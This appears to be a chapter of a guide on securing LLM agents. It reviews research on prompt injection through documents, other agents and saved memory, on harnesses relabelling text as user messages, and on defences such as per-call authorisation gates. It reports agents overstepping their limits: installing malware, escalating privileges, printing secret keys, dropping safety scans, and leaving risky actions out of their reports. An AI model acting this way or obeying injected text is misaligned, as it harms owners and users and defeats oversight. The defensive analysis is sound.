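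In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would install malware on the machine that hosted them. They delivered the instruction in three ways. In the first, a malicious user sent it to an agent with access to a command terminal. In the second, an innocent user asked such an agent a question that led it to retrieve a document in which an attacker had hidden the instruction. In the third, the agent that read the document had no terminal but could pass the instruction to another agent that did.

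The researchers tried 18 models that were current in July 2025:

- OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini
- Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus
- Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro
- Mistral's Magistral Medium, Mistral Large, Mistral Small and Devstral
- the open-weight models Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4, Qwen3 14B, Qwen3 30B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 adapted for calling tools

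| Who or what delivered the instruction | Models that installed the malware | Models that held out |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | Llama 4 |
| A retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | None |

These figures are shares of models, so they are a poor measure of how often an attack works. Lupinacci and colleagues wrote six versions of the malicious prompt, ran each up to three times, and counted a model as vulnerable if a single run succeeded. With up to 18 tries, a model that rarely followed the malicious prompt could easily count as vulnerable. The paper also gives some rates for individual prompts, which show the same pattern. The most effective prompt had an attack success rate of 77.8% through a retrieved document and 100% through another agent.

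The three models that had resisted the document all installed the malware when another agent asked. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models inherently trust other agents and apply weaker safety standards to them than to people. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because it changed more than who made the request. The receiving agent's only job was to carry out the other agent's instructions. It also received the command without the persuasive text that had surrounded it in the document and might have given the attack away. Sending the same bare command from a human user would have separated these explanations.

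Whatever the explanation, the agent with the terminal ran a command from someone who had no right to use the terminal. The user would have had no reason to suspect this, because in every successful attack through a document or another agent, the user still got a correct answer to their question.

Five models also recognised that the direct request was malicious and carried it out anyway. Lupinacci and colleagues describe a pattern of "capability implies permission", in which a model treats having a tool as permission to use it. If that is right, the choice of tools an agent has matters a good deal, even when the model can spot an attack.

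The route table needs another rule for agents that talk to each other. If agent A can send text to agent B, every source that can reach A can also reach B. Suppose Ana adds a second agent that reads the mailbox, has no other tools, and passes tasks to the assistant. This agent can do almost nothing on its own, but a message from it may repeat what Carla wrote, so Ana should treat the message as coming from Carla unless something outside the two models shows otherwise.

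### Text that the harness relabels

Another agent's message can also gain authority from the way the harness presents it. Harnesses label each piece of text in the model's context with a role. System messages hold the developer's instructions, user messages hold the user's requests, and tool messages hold what tools return, including the contents of files and web pages. Developers train models to give these roles different weight, which is called an instruction hierarchy. Under OpenAI's published rules for its models, for example, instructions in tool output have no authority by default.

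This training helps only if the labels are right. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *When Context Gets Root* that harnesses sometimes apply the wrong labels. When an agent hands work to a helper agent, returns to a long-running goal or starts a scheduled task, the harness builds a new context and carries some of the old text into it. If the harness presents that text as a user message, the text gains authority, even if it came from a stranger's file.

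He and colleagues order the levels as tool < user < system. If *P*(*c*) is the level at which a piece of text *c* first entered, and *P*′(*c*) is its level in the rebuilt context, then an escalation has occurred when

*P*′(*c*) > *P*(*c*).

When an attacker's text takes the user's place in the input, the model may follow its instruction hierarchy perfectly and still do what the attacker wants, because it has no record of where the text came from. By contrast, a well-trained model can learn to distrust an injection that only claims to come from the user.

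The experiments covered six coding harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Kimi and OpenCode) and 13 attack goals, such as stealing credentials or deleting a database. When the malicious text stayed at the tool level, three known injection methods achieved none of the goals on Claude Code, Codex or Kimi, and at most 7 on Gemini CLI, the weakest of the six. When the harness raised the text to the user level, the attacks achieved all 13 goals on all six, with up to ten tries at each goal.

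The paper's headline mean success rate for escalation from tool to user level is 97.3%, but it counts only runs in which the relabelling had already happened. Over all attempts, the rate ranged from 31.7% on Claude Code to 100% on Codex, and averaged about 65% across the nine combinations of harness and permission setting.

Escalation from tool to system level succeeded in a mean of 80.3% of attempts, but this counts only the last stage of the attack, after the attacker's text has become part of the agent's configuration. Getting the text there succeeded between 46.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the harness. On Claude Code with its safety reviewer switched on, the two stages succeeded 46.2% and 76.5% of the time, or about 35% for the whole attack if the stages are independent. The 80.3% also comes from a version that kept the harmful part in a separate file. When the system-level text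 stated the harm openly, the attacks succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of goal and configuration, and none of those 55 were on Claude Code.

Even the lower figures are high enough to matter to an attacker who can try several times. The attacks also got past a defence that many owners would rely on. Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code can have a second model review each proposed action and block those that are risky and that the user didn't request. Without the reviewer, the ordinary injections achieved only one goal across these three harnesses, on Qwen Code, and with it they achieved none. After a relabelling, the attacks again achieved all 13 goals on all three harnesses, even with the reviewer on. In one case the reviewer correctly rated an action high-risk but allowed it because the history it received appeared to show the user's approval.

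That case is better evidence that labels matter than the helper agents' behaviour is, because the reviewer had noticed the danger and gave the user's supposed approval as its reason. A helper starts with a fresh context, so it lacks both the label and whatever the main agent learned by inspecting the file. Either could explain why it goes ahead where the main agent refused.

The finding may also explain part of what Lupinacci and colleagues saw. If a harness delivers one agent's request to another as a user message, the second agent may obey because the request appears to come from its user, even if it has no special trust in other agents.

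Ana therefore has to check how text moves inside the harness as well as how it gets in. If the assistant can schedule tasks, it could save a request from Carla's email and receive it next week as if a member of staff had written it. For every feature that saves text and presents it to the model again, Ana needs to know which role the harness gives the text and whether anything outside the model still records who wrote it.

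### Taking more privilege than the task needs

An agent can also exceed its owner's intentions when nobody is trying to misuse it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks about an appointment. The agent could use a tool that only reads the calendar, but it might choose one that opens the user's whole workspace, including email and files. Both tools return the right answer, but the broader one exposes much more if something goes wrong.

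Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, contains 544 simulated tasks with six tools each. Three of the tools carry low privilege and three carry high privilege, and any of the six can do the job. Two language models and then human experts checked this, because using a powerful tool would be reasonable if the modest ones couldn't finish the task. The low-privilege tools sometimes return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, that have nothing to do with permissions. The agent has five turns. Its choice of a tool *t*ₕ counts as over-privileged if some sufficient tool *t*ₗ that it has not yet tried has

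*p*(*t*ₗ) < *p*(*t*ₕ),

where *p* is the level of privilege.

Six of the eleven models chose a high-privilege tool while a low-privilege one was still untried in more than 30% of tasks. The small open-weight models Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 64.9% and 55.9% of tasks, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors led even GPT-5.2 to choose high-privilege tools more often. It chose one at the outset in only 5 of the 544 tasks, but did so in another 13 after trying one low-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two, with one still untried.

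The agents chose over-privileged tools partly because they didn't know which tools were powerful. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on eight models and stated each tool's level of privilege in its description. Over-privileged choices fell by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed escalation until the agent had tried the ordinary tools. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege helped more, but even with the best combination, agents completed only 51.1% of tasks without a high-privilege tool, up from 18.8%.

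In ToolPrivBench, the agent always has a safe alternative to an over-privileged choice. Real tasks sometimes have none, because the file is missing or the user has no access to it. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple requests, such as summarising a file, and simulated ordinary errors. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs, the agent did something the researchers rated as a medium or severe risk. The agents left about half of these actions out of their final reports.

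That total covers far more than privilege, including false claims of success, intrusive web searches and unrequested emails. A language model did most of the labelling, but the labels agreed well with experts' judgements. The same method found only one medium-risk action and no severe ones in 406 successful runs without errors, so the difference clearly came from the errors.

Privilege escalation appeared in two of the seven scenarios. In one, the agent had to summarise a file that it lacked permission to read. In the other, the user wanted a value from a file that required administrator rights. The table shows how often agents using GPT-5 sought or used higher privileges, out of 18 runs for each combination.

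| Scenario | Claw Code | Codex | HAL | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission to read the file | 1 | 6 | 1 | 14 |
| File requires administrator rights | 10 | 11 | 7 | 16 |

The model is the same throughout, so the large differences in the first row come from the harness. Some of the cases are arguable, because a user who asks for a value in a protected file may well want the agent to use administrator rights, especially on a machine that grants them without a password. The count also includes agents that only checked whether they could get these rights.

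In a less debatable case, an agent that couldn't open a file searched the machine and found that it had administrator rights. It then printed all of the machine's environment variables, which exposed the value it wanted along with the researchers' own OpenAI key. It could instead have used its administrator rights to read the file, or asked the user first.

Newer models don't clearly solve this problem. In a small pilot by Jha and colleagues with Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, 53 of 80 runs contained at least one medium or severe action. Among OpenAI's models, five of the thirteen kinds of risky behaviour became more common as capability rose. Privilege escalation was not one of the five, so this doesn't contradict the low rates that Yang and colleagues found for some strong models. A capable model may choose a less privileged tool when one is available, but still find inventive ways around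 an obstacle when there is no such tool.

### Why the same permissions allow manipulation and overreach

This kind of overreach differs from manipulation in where the action comes from. Carla's refund goes wrong because of text she supplied, and a perfect record of who wrote what would reveal that. When an agent uses administrator rights to finish a summary, the same record would show only a legitimate user making a legitimate request. A filter for injected instructions would find none. Ana's route table would also miss the overreach, because a column for Ana herself would have "Yes" in every row.

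In terms of the set of intended actions *I*(*u*, *g*), manipulation usually involves the wrong requester *u*, while overreach involves an action that the purpose *g* doesn't call for. Both failures require an action in *P*, the set that the access rules allow. An agent without administrator rights can't use them for an attacker or when a file won't open. Removing the permission prevents both failures, whereas training a model to distrust strangers addresses only manipulation.

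An attacker can also exploit overreach without giving the agent any instructions. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, consider an adversary who can only make a service fail temporarily, for example by using up a request allowance that several programs share. Suppose an agent has to scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it. If the adversary makes the scanner fail while the upload service still works, the agent may choose to upload the report unscanned.

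Ma and colleagues tested seven models on tasks that involved changing files, uploading them or querying databases. When they made the protective step fail, the agent continued without the protection in 41 of 249 runs, or 16%. When they introduced faults at random, it did so in 9 of 247, or 4%. An attacker who knows which service to disrupt can therefore make an agent drop a protection considerably more often than random faults would. In 39 of the 50 runs that lost a protection, the agent still completed the task, so an owner who checked only the results would not have noticed the loss.

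In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues found that telling an agent about the problem was not enough. In 68 runs, the agent kept planning the unprotected action after a genuine report that the required check had not passed. Protections held when a control outside the model tested the required conditions immediately before each sensitive action. Agents lost a protection 97 times in 288 runs without this control and never in 576 runs with it.

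Ana can extend her table to cover overreach by adding the legitimate tasks. For each task, she lists the narrowest permission it needs and any broader one the assistant could use if the narrow one failed. She should remove any broader permission that no task needs. If some tasks need it, it has to stay, and something other than the model must check at each call whether the current task needs it.

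## Authorising each action instead of each tool

A check on whether a task needs an action must cover the action's details. A $150 refund to a customer's registered account and a $150 refund to an account that Carla supplied by email use the same tool and differ only in the account number. Agent frameworks commonly leave it to the developer to check that number.

### Exposing a tool and authorising a call

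An owner exposes a tool to an agent by adding it to the list of tools the model can call. Mellafe Zuvic calls this capability gating and distinguishes it from per-call authorisation, which checks the values in each call. Many frameworks also check each call against a schema, which describes the arguments' names and types. A schema can reject an amount written as a word, but it accepts any well-formed account number, including an attacker's.

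In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of three frameworks for building agents (LangChain, its companion LangGraph, and LlamaIndex) and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. None of the four had, by default, a deterministic check that examines the values in each call before the tool runs and blocks any call it cannot verify.

| Software | What it checks by default | What it leaves to the developer |
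|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | That the tool exists and, in common cases, that the arguments have the right form | Any rule about values. Callbacks can observe a call, but their return value does not stop it. |
| LlamaIndex | That a tool of that name exists | Any rule about values. A person approves calls only if the tool's author programs that step. |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | A fixed list of permitted actions and the scope of the owner's Stripe key | Any rule about the amount, customer or payment in one transaction |

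Mellafe Zuvic connected LangChain to a simulated merchant and gave it a fixed model output containing a call to redirect the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain ran the call, and a companion test on LlamaIndex had the same result.

The audit is one researcher's reading of particular versions, and later releases could change the defaults. It doesn't cover Stripe's remote server, which may apply its own checks. Mellafe Zuvic presents the findings as documented design choices that make the developer responsible, and claims no software vulnerability. Ana can test her installed version by repeating the demonstration. She connects the refund tool to a simulated payment system, submits a call with an account that no rule permits, and sees whether the simulation records a payment.

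### ScopeGate's checks on two refunds

Mellafe Zuvic also wrote ScopeGate, a program that stands between the model and its tools and decides on each call without consulting a language model. Suppose Ana puts it in front of the refund tool and gives it a list of verified customer accounts. Carla's email then persuades the assistant to propose a $150 refund to an account that isn't on the list. ScopeGate makes its checks in this order:

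1. **Scope.** The policy has to name the tool. It names the refund tool, so the call goes on to the next check. A misspelled or invented tool would fail here.
2. **Permitted values.** The account has to be in the verified set. It isn't, so ScopeGate denies the call and the refund tool never runs.
3. **Money ceiling.** The amount has to be a finite number between zero and the limit. With a limit of $200, this refund would have passed.
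4. **Idempotency key.** This is a unique label that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. It has to come from the trusted software around the model.
5. **Default deny.** A call runs only if it has passed every check, and any error counts as a denial.

An early prototype of ScopeGate checked whether an amount exceeded the monetary limit. The special value computers use for "not a number" (NaN) got past this check because the comparison is false for NaN. ScopeGate now requires the amount to be within range, which NaN never is.

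Suppose the $150 goes to a verified customer whom the company owes nothing. ScopeGate allows the refund because the policy names the tool, the account is in the verified set, the amount is below $200 and the harness supplies a key. The policy contains nothing about what the company owes. The published procedure doesn't check who requested the refund either, so Ben's $180 refund also passes if his friend is a verified customer.

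ScopeGate did well in tests of calls that its policy forbids. It denied all 48 calls designed to evade it with tricks such as altered account names. In another test, the language model GLM-5.2 received the reason for each denial and tried again for 40 rounds. It produced 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate blocked them all, though zero successes in 29 doesn't show that a bypass is impossible. In a simulated payment service, two cheaper models attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate stopped every attempt. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a control test, but ten is too few to show how often it would obstruct normal work.

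### Why the policy must not come from the model

Carla's email can change the account that the assistant proposes, but not the list that ScopeGate checks that account against. If the model wrote or extended the list, the email could corrupt it along with the call.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, prove a general version of this. If a model reads the same text once from someone authorised to order an action and once from someone who is not, a deterministic rule that uses only the text and the user's request must give the same answer both times. It therefore either permits an unauthorised action or refuses an authorised one. The rule also needs to know who wrote the text, and that information has to come from outside the model.

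Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of a policy come from model output, even indirectly, at any stage. Indirect routes are easy to overlook. Suppose ScopeGate takes its verified accounts from the customer database and the assistant can edit customer records. Carla can ask the assistant to update her bank details and then ask for a refund. By the time ScopeGate checks her new account, it is already in the verified set, so both calls pass.

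The requirement also rules out having a model draft the policy in advance, so Ana has to write it by hand. People who build more elaborate checks have found this too burdensome and let models do some of the work.

### Rules about where a request has been

ScopeGate checks each call on its own and keeps no record of what led to it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, from January 2026, presents SEAgent, which keeps such a record. SEAgent uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy applies to every component and no component can relax it. It builds a graph of each round of work, with an arrow wherever information passes between a user, an agent, a tool or a database. Before a tool call runs, SEAgent checks the path that led to it against a set of rules.

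The rules refer to each tool's labels, which describe what the tool acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, whether its output is trustworthy and whether that output is private. One rule forbids any path from a tool that returns unfiltered outside content to a moderately or highly sensitive tool that writes or executes. If Ana labels the mailbox as the first kind of tool and the refund tool as the second, the agent cannot issue a refund after reading Carla's email in the same round, and this also blocks refunds for honest claims.

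Ben's request, by contrast, goes straight from him to the assistant to the refund tool, and none of the paper's rules match that path. The rules can refer to agents, tools and databases but not to users, so Ana couldn't write a rule about engineers. SEAgent protects users from each other by keeping their contexts separate, which doesn't help when Ben misuses the assistant in his own session. SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches, so Ana has to anticipate every dangerous path, whereas ScopeGate requires her to list what is safe.

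The main attack test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks that include planted text meant to redirect the agent. The attack success rate was 39.1% without protection and 0% with SEAgent. One would expect this result when the tools are labelled correctly and the rules are written for these attacks. The only test of confused deputies was a single case study, in which an untrusted search agent asked a smart-lock agent to open a door and SEAgent blocked the request.

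The paper measured task success on a different benchmark, API-Bank. When each task was rewritten as a single request, SEAgent's agent made the correct tool calls 68% to 75% of the time, depending on the number of tools, compared with 63% to 79% for an unprotected agent. SEAgent clears the model's context after each round and uses a separate memory component to bring back relevant entries with their origins. With this component on and the original dialogues in use, SEAgent's agent averaged 68.3% correct, compared with 73.0% for the unprotected agent. On tasks with two tools, the figures were 50.0% and 74.4%.

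SEAgent wrongly blocked only two of the rewritten tasks. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or making an appointment. The paper's remedy is to label Wikipedia as trusted, but the public can edit it, so this would reopen the kind of route the rule is meant to close. In these tests, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. Ana would need to decide the label for each tool, agent and database.

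### Rights shared by everyone who influenced the action

Conflux, which Buckley and Schroeder de Witt published in November 2026, keeps track of people and their rights. It records every principal, meaning a user or agent, whose information has reached the model. Let *C*(*a*) be the set of principals who have influenced a proposed action *a*. With *R* again as the relation of permitted pairs, the action may run only if

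(*u*, *a*) ∈ *R* for every *u* ∈ *C*(*a*).

Each new source can therefore only reduce what the agent may do. Ben gets no refund because (Ben, refund) is not in *R*. Carla's email adds her to the set, so it can't lead to a refund or a GPU job. If the assistant saves a note after reading her email, Conflux records her as one of the note's authors, and the note still can't lead to a refund two weeks later. Conflux doesn't have to recognise any of these requests as an attack.

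It also blocks the refund that Carla is owed. Even if a member of support staff has approved it, the assistant has read Carla's email, and she has no right to issue refunds. This extends the rule that David C relayed, under which an agent's privileges drop to those of the party whose information it reads, and it has the same drawback. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest ordering the work so that the agent acts before it reads text that would restrict it, but that doesn't help when the action depends on the text. The staff member could start a new session and type in the details of the claim, but the assistant would then save them little work.

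Conflux takes its permissions from the organisation's existing access rules, so Ana has no new policy language to learn. She does need an accurate record of who supplied every input, which is hard to get. For example, a message gateway could deliver a colleague's instruction but withhold the correction that followed. The gateway would change what the model does without being recorded as the source of any input, so the guarantee wouldn't apply. The guarantee also requires every action to go through the check, with a second check when the action runs.

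Buckley and Schroeder de Witt tested this rule on 351 symbolic cases, without a language model, and make no claim about how much useful work an agent could do under it. Of those cases, 208 could be completed safely and 48 were vulnerable to attack.

| Whose rights the rule checks | Safe tasks completed | Vulnerable cases that got through |
|---|---|---|
| The requester's only | 208 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
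| Everyone who might have written an input | 173 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Everyone who actually contributed | 208 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

Poor records therefore prevented 35 of the 208 safe tasks, and better records allowed all 35. These figures are weak evidence about office assistants, for which most requests begin with somebody else's email. The researchers' AgentDojo runs only read data, so they don't show whether Conflux stops harmful actions in practice or how many tasks it would prevent.

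### Permissions derived from the request

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) bases permissions on the task instead of on people's access rights. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy that lists the permitted tools and the values they may receive. Ordinary code then checks every call against the policy and blocks anything that isn't listed.

The agent may learn during the task that it needs more permissions. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email contains a request to post a summary of recent emails to the chat service Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools to read mail and post to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model restricts the posting tool to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains planted instructions to forward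 the whole inbox to a stranger, which would require permission to send email.

Progent treats these changes differently. If *A* is the set of calls that the current policy allows and *A*′ the set under the proposed policy, the change is a narrowing when

*A*′ ⊆ *A*,

and it takes effect automatically. An expansion needs approval. A solver, a program that settles questions in formal logic, determines which kind of change it is. Planted text can fool the model into proposing an expansion but can't disguise the expansion as a narrowing.

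Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. Shi and colleagues report that the agent stayed about as useful as before. Only 6% of the policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval, so a person could plausibly review them.

The protection depends on how the owner handles those 6%. Progent can refuse all expansions, send them to a person or accept them all. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious tool results could lead the updates to relax the policy. The solver can detect such a change, but only a refusal stops it. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Progent's own scripts apply updates without confirmation. In 8 of 80 sessions in that study, an update based on a false notice added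 a payment to the attacker's account.

Fei and colleagues also measured how setting a policy too early affects an agent's ability to complete later tasks. They gave an agent using GPT-4o mini two tasks in succession, with no attack. When Progent wrote a policy for the first request and kept it, the agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions. When Progent wrote a new policy for each request, the agent completed the second task in 41 of 60.

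Ana has to do little before Progent can run, but it protects her less than it would if she were the assistant's only user. If Ben asks for a $180 refund, the policy derived from his request permits exactly that refund. Ana can add rules that apply to every task, and could forbid refunds in engineers' sessions if the harness can reliably identify those sessions.

### Authorisations that exist only in the conversation

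A check that derives permissions from the user's words needs to keep those words. When a long conversation nearly fills the context window, the harness uses a model to summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary, a process called context compaction. If a permission exists only in the conversation, only the model's account of it remains afterwards.

Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Each time, the harness presented the resulting summary as a user message. Earlier work by He and colleagues showed that this kind of relabelling can make a model obey text from a stranger's file. The relabelling also undermines Progent, a check outside the model, because Progent treats the latest user message as the request.

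To test this, Fei and colleagues had a user give an agent their landlord's account number and ask what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number as a plain fact. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the month's rent. A policy based on the user's own words never permitted payment to the notice's account. A policy based on the summary permitted it in 290 of 320 cases (91%) when GPT-4o wrote the policy, and in 59% when the newer GPT-5.5 did. In a further test, an agent using GPT-5.4 mini sent money to the attacker's account in 33 of 80 sessions.

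The summarising models weren't careless about attacks. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 flagged injected instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address. They rarely flagged an account number stated as ordinary information, because honest notices contain those too. Fei and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any check that has only the text to go on:

*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A).

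Here *p*_L is the chance that the check permits a payment to the account in a legitimate record, and *p*_A is the same chance for a forged record. *P*_L and *P*_A are the probability distributions of the text in the two cases. TV is their total variation distance, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If the attacker imitates a genuine notice perfectly, the distance is 0, and the check accepts the forgery as often as the genuine notice, even with a better summary or a stronger model.

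Leaving the attacker's account out of the summary does not reliably prevent a transfer to it. Of 410 banking policies based on summaries that omitted the account, 78 still permitted the attacker's transfer because they allowed a payment to anyone.

Fei and colleagues instead have the agent work from the summary while the check reads only the original user messages. The harness attaches a cryptographic tag to each message on arrival and keeps the message unchanged. The check needs every tagged message, in order. If one is missing, such as a later message that cancels a payment, the policy permits no action.

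They replayed 40 attacked AgentDojo sessions to compare the options. With the summary as a user message and no gate, the attacker achieved 7 goals and the agent completed 9 of the user's tasks. With the gate and the summary presented as a tool result, the attacker achieved none and the agent completed 19. An agent with the full conversation completed 27, so most of the remaining loss comes from the summary and not from the gate.

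A simpler filter that ignores messages marked as summaries worked equally well while the conversation stayed inside one running program. OpenAI has used a similar rule in Codex's reviewer since October 2026. The tags matter when the harness saves the conversation to a file that the agent can edit, because an attacker can then use the agent to replay old messages.

A check can't protect a value that the user tells the agent to take from someone else's text, even if it has a perfect record of the user's words. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* describes a case where a homeowner asks an agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker's message supplies a different ID. The agent carries out the planned steps in the right order but gives the wrong person access.

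### Identical calls with different purposes

Suppose Ana applies each design separately to her assistant. She gives ScopeGate the verified accounts, uses SEAgent with the paper's rules and an untrusted mailbox, and runs Progent without standing rules. Given how these systems work, four refunds to verified customers should have these results.

| Refund | ScopeGate | SEAgent | Conflux | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
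| Ben requests one for his friend | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Carla's email triggers one while the assistant is sorting mail | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked unless someone approves the expansion |
| Support staff request one that is owed, after the assistant has read the claim | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Support staff request one that isn't owed, in a session with no email | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

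The first row supports the view that the whole problem is one of coarse permissions. Conflux stops Ben's refund with a rule about his rights, even though the refund seemed to be a failure of the model's judgement. Any check that had the requester's identity could do the same. A check with better information is therefore the right fix for some failures that seem to need a wiser model.

The last row is harder. Let *z* be all the information available to a check about a call: the tool, the arguments, the requester and the sources that influenced it. If a refund that is owed and one that isn't have the same *z*, a deterministic check *d*(*z*) must allow both or block both. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove a similar result about access rules. When two actions are both permitted and only one serves the task, the rules and the record of who influenced the agent aren't enough to identify the right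 one. Identifying it requires a goal stated by the user or a model's interpretation of what the user wants.

Having a model infer the purpose brings back the original weakness, because the model would have to read the conversation, email or claim, and an attacker may have written some of it. For example, the code that enforced Progent's policies after compaction worked correctly, but the attacker had influenced what those policies permitted. A second model that only reviews purposes could still catch many attacks, but its decision would also depend on text that others can change.

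### Declaring purposes in advance

Two refunds can look identical because the check uses too little information. Ana could require every refund call to include a claim number. Ordinary code would then confirm that the claim belongs to this customer, that a member of support staff approved it for this amount, and that nobody has paid it yet. The refund that isn't owed would fail for lack of an approved claim, however convincing the request. She could also have each approval create a permission that works once, for one account and one amount, which would leave the assistant no discretion over the payment.

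This works well for work as regular as refunds, and it stops the model from causing a large class of failures. But somebody has to foresee the purposes and maintain the records. If a manager wants to send a customer $30 as an apology for a late delivery, the assistant can't do it until someone adds a category for such payments. An agent working under a policy fixed at the first request completed 7 of 60 tasks, which gives some idea of how badly a narrow declaration fits later work, although a company's list of purposes would be broader than one request.

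The assistant must also be unable to change the records that the check uses. If it reads Carla's email, decides that her parcel arrived broken and marks the claim as approved, the check will find an approved claim and allow the payment. Having a second agent approve claims doesn't solve this if Carla's words can reach that agent too. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve someone else's access, so permissions that look harmless individually can be dangerous together. The paper proposes mapping which agents can influence each other before granting such permissions. It offers a formal theory and an illustrative example, but no test on real systems.

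A person can approve the claims instead. Carla may still deceive that person about the parcel, as she could have before the company had an assistant, but she can no longer get paid by persuading the model alone. However, a person then has to look at every claim.

Some tasks have no purpose that anyone could usefully declare. If Ana asks the assistant to look into the week's complaints and fix what it can, she relies on it to work out what each case needs. She can let it read the complaints and draft remedies for a person to carry out. If it carries them out itself, a model's reading of customers' emails will determine which permitted actions it takes.

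## Keeping planted instructions out of memory and files

An assistant that reads customers' emails may also save parts of them, and what it saves can affect later sessions that have nothing to do with the sender. Carla got a refund because the assistant had saved her false rule that her orders qualify for refunds without a return.

### How an email becomes a company rule

The attack takes four steps, and at each one the assistant uses a permission that Ana gave it on purpose.

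| Step | What the assistant does | Permission it uses | Why Ana gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Opens Carla's email while sorting the mailbox | Read every message | To find out what customers need |
| Store | Saves the payment rule as a note | Write notes | To keep facts that help later |
| Retrieve | Loads the note two weeks later | Read notes | To use those facts |
| Act | Pays Carla | Refund up to $200 | To pay claims for support staff |

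An access rule can control whether the assistant may write to the memory file, but not what it may write there. Saving a note that a customer prefers phone calls is the same operation on the same file as saving a note that a customer needn't return goods. If Ana withdrew write permission, the assistant couldn't save either note.

Carla's rule gains authority in the note because the note, unlike the email, doesn't show who sent it. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that current agents have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from. When the assistant loads Carla's rule, the rule appears beside notes that staff dictated and looks just like them.

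Dash and colleagues identify four ways agents write to long-term memory. Text can contain an explicit instruction to save something. The developer can instruct the agent to keep whatever seems relevant, which is how the assistant saved Carla's rule, so her email didn't need to contain a command. The harness can save a summary when the context window fills up or the session ends. Some agents also write a reusable procedure, called a skill, after finishing a task.

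An attacker who can talk to the agent can poison its memory without planting a document. MINJA (Dong et al., 2025) introduced poisoning through ordinary queries, and *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) describes it as an attack by someone who only sends the agent prompts. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls such attacks impractical because the attacker would need the user's credentials. That objection is fair for a personal assistant, but in a company Ben has his own credentials, and if all the staff share one memory, a false note from his session can affect everyone else's.

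### How often agents save and follow planted text

Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and Nous Research's HERMES, on 3,240 cases. Both used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. In one session, the agent did an ordinary task that involved planted text, and the researchers then searched its memory for the planted instruction. In a later session, they asked a related question and checked whether the agent's answer or actions followed the instruction. The table shows how often the agent saved the instruction and how often it followed the instruction after saving it.

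| What the attacker planted | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: followed | HERMES: saved | HERMES: followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command to save something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| A command that waits for the user to say yes | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| A claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| A false fact that seems worth keeping | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
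| A false record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| An extra step in a new skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attempts that worked from start to finish, which averaged about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. For a false fact, the closest match to Carla's rule, the shares were 0.5% and 27%. HERMES saved more freely, and it put its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, which gave a stranger's sentence the same authority as the developer's instructions. OpenClaw retrieved memory only when the model called a search tool.

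Even at OpenClaw's low rate, the risk from a saved note grows over time, because the agent can follow it in any later session. With a 5.9% chance in each of 20 independent sessions, the chance that the agent follows the note at least once would be about 70%. The true figure could be much lower, since the agent may never follow some notes, but Carla gets these repeated chances without doing anything more.

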